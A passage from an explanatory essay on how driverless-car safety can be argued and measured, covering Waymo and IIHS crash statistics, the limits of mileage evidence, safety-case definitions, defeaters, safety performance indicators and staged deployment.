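Human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, which takes a car 4 million hours at 25 mph. Matching that rate is about 2,500 times less demanding than the flight target, but demonstrating it would still take a long time. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) wrote that a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation had reached the same conclusion about cars as the two older papers had about software. Another message in the discussion quotes RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for a fleet of 100 cars. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 90 deaths, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The message objects that the fleet is tiny, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it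 would need over 40 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, though its fleet is growing.

These calculations assume that the car and the world stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) responded to the RAND figures by arguing that every software update and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. For example, a release in August 2025 introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so miles driven before then could not have revealed it. Earlier miles are also weaker evidence of how the car will perform in a new city, or on streets where people have learned to step out in front of robotaxis.

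Discarding all earlier miles after each update would be too strict, because most of the software and most of the world stay the same. But even the miles driven since the latest update can provide some evidence. Suppose a release drives 4 million miles in a week before the next one replaces it. At the human rates in Waymo's cities, that distance would produce about 15 crashes with an injury. A release that had only three would almost certainly have a lower rate than the human average. At the national human rate, the same distance would produce about 0.04 deaths, so a week without a death would provide almost no evidence about the release's fatality rate.

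### Measuring risk without a list of hazards

Because of the heavy tail, a developer can't find all the hazards one by one, but can still measure their total rate. After 10 million miles in the many-hazard city, 99% of the hazards are unseen, yet the 1,000 encounters are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 6%. A crash record includes crashes from causes that nobody listed, in proportion to how often they happen, so a developer can argue from crash statistics without assuming that the designers described the environment completely. This is the strongest reply to pessimism about unknown hazards, and Waymo has now driven enough miles to make it.

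Waymo's published record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares this record with police-reported crashes and miles driven by people in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

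| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance affects the last row most because it has only three crashes. The 95% range for its reduction is about 85% to 99%, compared with 79% to 85% for injuries of any kind. Those ranges leave out uncertainty about the human figures. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also could not compare driving at the same times of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of these problems looks large enough to reverse the result.

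Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a figure that again came from Waymo, its driverless cars had 64 such crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%).

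The results for smaller groups were much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it was based on very few miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but that was based on three crashes, and the uncertainty range ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Waymo's later and larger record, the cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

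Insurance claims show the same pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Three kinds of record, each with different weaknesses, all indicate that Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes on city streets than the human drivers around them.

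Ladkin thought RAND's pessimism about both injuries and deaths still held. Waymo has since driven enough miles to overturn it for injuries, mainly because the difference from human drivers is so large, but it still holds for deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so the study's total of zero is weak evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result on deaths alone.

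Having fewer crashes than human drivers is also a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate does not make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using its safety case rather than this comparison.

### What an average leaves open

A low average injury rate can conceal the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a fault sent a car into a crowd once per billion miles and killed 20 people each time. It would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, twice the average for human drivers, yet there would be a 76% chance of seeing no such crash in 271 million miles. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of a million tickets will probably not include. The low number of serious injuries makes many less extreme faults unlikely,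 but no record of this length can rule out a fault this rare. Evidence that the car doesn't have one must therefore come from its design.

The average also describes only the roads where the data was collected. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and its current cities have hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance carries over to similar places. Human drivers' injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86 across all five areas. A new city can also produce its own evidence quickly. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 56 injury crashes, and Waymo had about seven. For serious injuries, the figures are about two and zero. A fleet no better than human drivers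 would have a 15% chance of also having none, so Waymo's "100%" reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta is weak evidence by itself. Until a city has enough miles of its own, anyone estimating the risk there has to use data from other cities and judge how similar they are.

Failures that affect many cars at once are harder still to judge from mileage. The usual margins of error are based on the assumption that one crash makes another no more likely. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but not for a faulty update or a disaster that affects the whole fleet at once. Yoshida writes in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. A stalled car that nobody hits adds nothing to the crash rate, even if it delays an ambulance.

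Miles driven are the wrong measure of experience with disasters that can disable a whole fleet, because a thousand cars driving through the same power cut provide evidence about only one power cut. Suppose a company's years of operation in each of its cities add up to 15, with no such disaster. By the rule of three, it can say with 95% confidence only that these disasters happen no more than once every five years per city. Another 100 million miles on ordinary days in the same cities would barely change that estimate. The company could test its response directly by running an exercise in which it cuts off its own cars' connections and traffic-signal data.

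## What can a safety case claim about an environment nobody can fully describe?

Koopman and Widen propose removing the words "for a given application in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. Under their definition, the argument must show that safety engineering has ensured the system "meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints". A constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or another aspect of the system. It might cap the overall crash rate or the risk to one group of people, or forbid a behaviour such as rolling through stop signs.

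### Safety without a fixed environment

Each change in the wording adds to what the developer has to show. In the last row of the table, "valid" and "sound" have their logical meanings.

| Change | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| No "given environment" | The car is acceptably safe wherever it ends up, even if all it can do there is reduce the risk |
| No "given application" | The car prevents misuse, such as a driver engaging a motorway feature on a road with crossing traffic |
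| Constraints instead of one level of risk | The car meets every constraint, since a good result on one does not make up for failing another |
| The whole service life | The argument still holds after updates, changes in the surroundings and the discovery of new hazards |
| A "sound" argument instead of a "valid" one | The premises are true, and the conclusion follows from them |

A human can still enforce the ODD under this definition, but the safety case then has to assign the job to that person openly.

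Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, 20 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis then replace the human drivers, and deaths fall to 50 a year, but 40 of those killed are pedestrians, twice as many as before. Koopman and Widen use a hypothetical case like this to show why some people would reject a system that reduces total harm. A constraint that pedestrians must not be worse off would rule this fleet out. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) had already argued that being safer than a human driver is not a sufficient test.

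Constraints can also cover situations that nobody has described. One of the paper's examples is a rule that a robotaxi must leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Another is to avoid a road where an earlier robotaxi has got stuck. The second rule works without anyone knowing why the first car got stuck, so it would help with a flood, a fallen cable or a hazard nobody had anticipated.

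Read literally, the proposal sets no limit on the developer's duty, which would cover how the car behaves in an earthquake, a riot or conditions that nobody has yet imagined. Koopman and Widen ask only for acceptable safety, however, so the car doesn't have to complete its trip in an earthquake as long as its response keeps the risk acceptable. They also call it unreasonable to expect designers to assess, before release, every risk that arises from the car's place in a wider traffic system.

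The definitions use the word "comprehensive" but contain no test for whether a set of constraints is complete, and some constraints may depend on court rulings that do not exist yet. A developer who replaces a list of conditions with a list of constraints still has an incomplete list, though probably a better one, because one constraint can cover many conditions. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion.

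### An argument for leaving the domain in heavy snow

The definitions state what a safety case must show, but not how to show it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works out part of a safety argument for automated lorries that drive between logistics hubs. The lorries' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The researchers use Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which a claim branches into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

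The top claim is that a lorry does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support it, and the last column of the table gives examples of suitable evidence.

| Claim | In heavy snow | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry correctly determines the value of each ODD attribute | It registers that the snowfall is heavy | Drives in snow that a separate instrument also measures, with a count of the heavy falls that the lorry missed |
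| It compares those values with the permitted ones and classifies an exit correctly | It finds that heavy snow is excluded and declares an exit | Software tests over many combinations of values, especially near the limits |
| An exit leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre | It leaves the traffic and stops | Trials in heavy snow, with the share of manoeuvres that ended in a minimal risk condition |

The claim about attributes splits again into one branch for road types and one for snowfall. A full argument would need a branch for every attribute in the ODD.

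All three steps have to work. Suppose the lorry detects 99% of heavy snowfalls, classifies 99.9% of those correctly and completes 98% of the manoeuvres it starts. It then responds properly to about 96.9% of these exits (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.98). Of the roughly 31 failures in every thousand exits, 10 come from missed snow, 1 from misclassification and 20 from the manoeuvre. Better snow detection alone could not raise the success rate above 98%.

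The researchers' original template lacked the claim about the manoeuvre. They added it when they applied the template to the lorry, and they treat the omission as a defect. Without the claim, the argument would have established that the lorry detects heavy snow and declares an exit, but not that it then carries out the manoeuvre.

Now suppose that a tanker has leaked diesel onto a slip road and the ODD has no attribute for spills. The lorry correctly identifies the slip road and the absence of snow, and correctly concludes that every stated condition holds. It therefore has no reason to start a manoeuvre, and it slides off the bend. Each supporting claim is true of this trip. The top claim does not apply, because the lorry met every written condition and so never left the ODD.

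Loba and colleagues accept that nobody can fully specify an open environment, and they expect engineers to revise the argument when experience reveals a gap. But the argument in the diagram does not require anyone to prove that the chosen attributes include everything that matters.

### York's claim about operating outside the domain

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this top-level claim into two, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it. Because it does this while keeping the old definition of a safety case, including the "given operating environment", a developer can take on much of the duty that Koopman and Widen want without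 waiting for a new definition.

The claim about operating outside the system's domain has three parts. The system must recognise when it is leaving the domain, follow a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside, and remain safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

An autonomous system often has to use an approximation to recognise when it is reaching an operating limit. In one of the guidance's examples, a car cannot directly measure whether rain exceeds the permitted intensity, so it uses the signal that switches the windscreen wipers to their fast setting. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. In another example, a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, applies a simpler limit of 12 km/h.

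When a system leaves its operating domain, its best strategy may be to return. A robot submarine that has sunk too deep can rise, but some conditions, such as a storm around a car, are outside the system's control. A drone that the wind has carried out to sea should not land, although landing may be the right response everywhere else. A satellite in trouble can enter a "safe mode", in which it points its solar panels at the sun and its antenna at the Earth and waits for commands. This works for many kinds of trouble, including some that its designers did not foresee. Cars have no response that is safe in so many situations, since a stopped car can itself be a hazard.

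For the crossings, developers model four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. They then look for ways each change of state could go wrong. For instance, a system that is outside its domain under human control should never start operating autonomously there. A handover to a person needs particular care. The guidance cites a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, far longer than the ten seconds after which UN Regulation 157 allows a car to start its minimal risk manoeuvre.

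Before choosing a strategy, the developer describes what the system may meet outside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues admit that people can analyse only the conditions they can imagine, and that some scenarios inside the domain will also go unidentified. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes the York method as one for "complex but known design domains", and it certainly works best there. For the diesel spill, the method would at least require an argument that the developer had included every relevant element of the domain. The suggested evidence is a validation report, which can document a careful search but cannot show that the search found everything.

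### Recording the doubt that something is missing

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, calls for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as footage of the lorry sliding off the road. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as finding that every test took place on clean tarmac.

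Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that whenever developers divide a claim into cases, they must add a side-claim that justifies the division. If they argue hazard by hazard, the side-claim is that they have identified all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. The lorry argument would need a similar side-claim that its list of attributes is complete.

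*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives a simple example. An electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The side-claim is that nothing else needs checking. A critic objects that the light may work now and fail next week. As long as the objection stands, the side-claim counts as unsupported, and so does the conclusion that depends on it. The electrician has to extend the argument to show that the light will keep working.

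The same procedure would work for the diesel spill if somebody thought of spills before the lorry went into service. A reviewer would attach the objection "spills reduce grip and are not in the list" to the side-claim. The developers could then refute it, change the argument or the lorry, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. They might add a monitor for wheel slip, which would also respond to ice, wet leaves and other spilled liquids.

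The objection "something else may be missing" is much harder to deal with, because nobody can refute it and no single change to the lorry will remove it. The developers can only accept it as a residual doubt, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow only if the risk is below a threshold for concern. That risk depends on how likely the doubt is to be justified and the worst that could follow. Engineers can estimate both for a named hazard, but for an unnamed one they have only overall statistics, such as the rate at which new kinds of event still appear, and these give no upper limit on the harm a single event could do.

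Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a finished safety argument should be indefeasible, meaning that its developers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Once developers reach that point, they may stop looking for objections. But Bloomfield and Rushby mainly discuss traditional systems such as flight controls, and they expect developers to have a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that modern AI lacks the known failure modes on which traditional safety cases rely. The safety case for a driverless car in an open city probably cannot fully meet Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, but applying the standard would show where the argument falls short.

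Putting numbers on the doubts can mislead. Suppose the lorry's developers are 95% confident in each of the three claims about an ODD exit, and 80% confident that the list of attributes is complete. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's methods adds up the doubts:

doubt in the conclusion ≤ 5% + 5% + 5% + 20% = 35%.

The developers can therefore be at least 65% confident in the conclusion. Deleting the side-claim about completeness raises the figure to 85%, even though it makes the argument worse. Bloomfield and Rushby point out this effect themselves. They calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, and use the figures to compare arguments or parts of them.

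Defeaters can also be abused. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial ones meant only to inflate confidence. A developer could list fifty easy objections, answer them all and leave out the one that matters. The paper therefore asks anyone who dismisses a defeater to give written reasons, so that a reviewer can check the reasons.

### Testing the safety case on the road

Some doubts about the environment cannot be settled before release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for them, "contextual doubt", which covers outside factors the developer does not control. It suggests monitoring the safety case during operation. UL 4600 had already required this monitoring for autonomous vehicles. According to Koopman and Widen, the standard recognises that a developer may expect the risk to be acceptable at release and still be substantially uncertain about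 it.

The standard deals with this remaining ignorance in three ways, the first of which is long lists of prompts. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these range from mandatory to recommended and include pitfalls. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each hazard alone. Prompts help most with things that are new to one company but familiar to others, such as a downed power line, but they cannot help with something that was new to everyone who wrote the list.

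UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities that each have a threshold and belong to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the evidence contradicts the claim. A count of hard-braking events on a dashboard becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone has decided what level would be too high and which claim it would undermine.

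The remaining mechanism is feedback from the field, where engineers trace each breach to its cause and correct the vehicle, the company's procedures or the safety case.

### Counting the exits that a car did not notice

Take the claim that unnoticed ODD exits add no more than one harmful event per 100 million miles. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the robotaxi causes harm once per 10,000 miles outside its ODD, and that an unnoticed exit lasts half a mile on average. One harmful event then corresponds to 20,000 exits. The claim therefore allows 20,000 unnoticed exits per 100 million miles, and the threshold is

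20,000 / 100 = 200 unnoticed exits per million miles.

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers a million miles in about a week. At the threshold, the fleet would have about 200 unnoticed exits in that week, but only one resulting harmful event in nearly two years. The indicator can therefore reveal a problem long before the crash record does.

The cars' own alarms cannot be used to count these exits, because the cars missed them. The company has to find them afterwards from other evidence. It could compare each car's route with weather radar and the city's records of closed roads. It could also run the stored camera recordings through software too large and slow to run in a car.

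Each method will miss some exits, but the overlap between them can be used to estimate roughly how many. Suppose that over a million miles the outside records reveal 120 exits and the slower software reveals 90, with 45 on both lists. The software found 37.5% of the exits in the outside records. If it found the same share of all exits, the total is about 90 / 0.375 = 240. The company has found only 165 different exits, which is below the threshold, but the estimated total is above it.

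This estimate assumes that the two methods miss exits independently. But a patch of fog may be both too local for the weather records and too faint for the software. The true total would then be higher than 240.

Both methods also check only for conditions already in the written ODD. To find an unlisted one, the company has to start from effects, such as wheel slip, near misses, sudden swerves, complaints and calls for remote help. Engineers can then check whether a listed condition explains each event. A cluster of skids on dry, mapped streets in good weather would be a reason to look for diesel, gravel or something else the ODD omits. This approach would still miss hazards that don't affect the car's behaviour, such as a hand signal that the car ignored without consequence.

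Loba and colleagues propose two indicators for their lorries: the share of heavy snowfalls that the lorry fails to detect and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that succeed. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the company looks for the cause and might then narrow the ODD, change the sensors or improve the manoeuvre. It might also revise the threshold, which is reasonable if new data show that exits are shorter or less dangerous than expected. But if a company raised the robotaxi's threshold from 200 to 400 just to stop the alert, it would double the harm that the claim permits.

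The researchers also insist that the safety argument must remain valid whenever vehicles are in service. A company that waits until it reaches 200 exits per million miles before acting has no margin left. It would do better to start investigating at, say, 100 and restrict the service at 150.

### Does the public pay for the lessons?

This monitoring takes place on public roads, so other people are exposed to hazards that the developer has not yet discovered. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the occupants and other road users bear the risk, while the engineers who build the car judge whether that risk is acceptable. A cyclist in the next lane, unlike a passenger, has not even chosen to use the car. Koopman and Widen are also concerned that companies may test immature technology disproportionately in vulnerable communities.

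One reply is that a company can start with a few cars. Suppose each car drives 150 miles a day, a new fault causes harm once every 100,000 miles on average, and engineers need two weeks to repair it after the first harmful event. The table shows how many more harmful events to expect before the repair.

| Fleet | Cars keep driving | All cars stop within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 0.2 | Less than 0.001 |
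| 1,000 cars | 21 | 0.06 |

Staged deployment greatly reduces the number of harmful events after the first, though it does not prevent the first. It also takes patience. Ten cars would need an average of 67 days to encounter this fault once, so a company that expanded after a month without an incident would have learned little about the fault.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a statistical version of this reply for aircraft. On the first day of service, engineers need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for the lifetime of the whole fleet. If a system has run for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n is about 50%. But if they have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no critical faults, another 10n hours without failure become likely, so each safe period can justify a longer one.

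This reasoning only partly applies to driverless cars. The 95% has to come from a thorough understanding of the system and its hazards, which the developer lacks in an open city. Early service also reveals little about any one very rare hazard, since ten cars would take about 1,800 years to meet a hazard that arises once in a billion miles. Even a small fleet can measure how often it meets such hazards overall, which is a better basis for deciding whether to expand.

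Another reply is to start with conservative limits. Limits that exclude named conditions, such as fog, protect people only from hazards that someone has thought of. A low speed limit gives broader protection. A car at 20 mph has 56% less kinetic energy than the same car at 30 mph, so it does less damage in a collision, whatever the cause. Keeping the car off motorways also prevents the fastest collisions. Neither measure helps when a car blocks an ambulance, and a slow car may be a danger on a fast road.

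Stopping rules reduce harm more than anything else in the table, but only if someone correctly identifies the event. Cruise initially treated the dragging of a pedestrian as a minor collision, and its cars stayed on the road for weeks. If the company writes the rule before release, with a threshold and a named person who must act on it, wishful thinking is less likely after a crash. The rule should also state who may restart the service. Waymo twice lifted its own restrictions on motorway driving before California took over that decision.

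Defenders of early release can also argue that if a robotaxi already injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road until its safety case is complete would cause more injuries than it prevented. Waymo's record makes this a serious argument in the cities where it operates. The argument is much weaker for a company with few miles of its own, because the company would be assuming the result that its early service is supposed to test. It also concerns only the total number of injuries, so it doesn't answer the objection of someone in a group whose risk has gone up.

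Learning after release is easiest to defend when the developer could not have learned the lesson earlier. Crossing lorries, flooded roads and stopped school buses were familiar hazards before cars failed to deal with them. A developer who first discovers such a hazard in service has exposed the public to a risk that a prompt list, a reviewer's objection or a day on a test track could have revealed.
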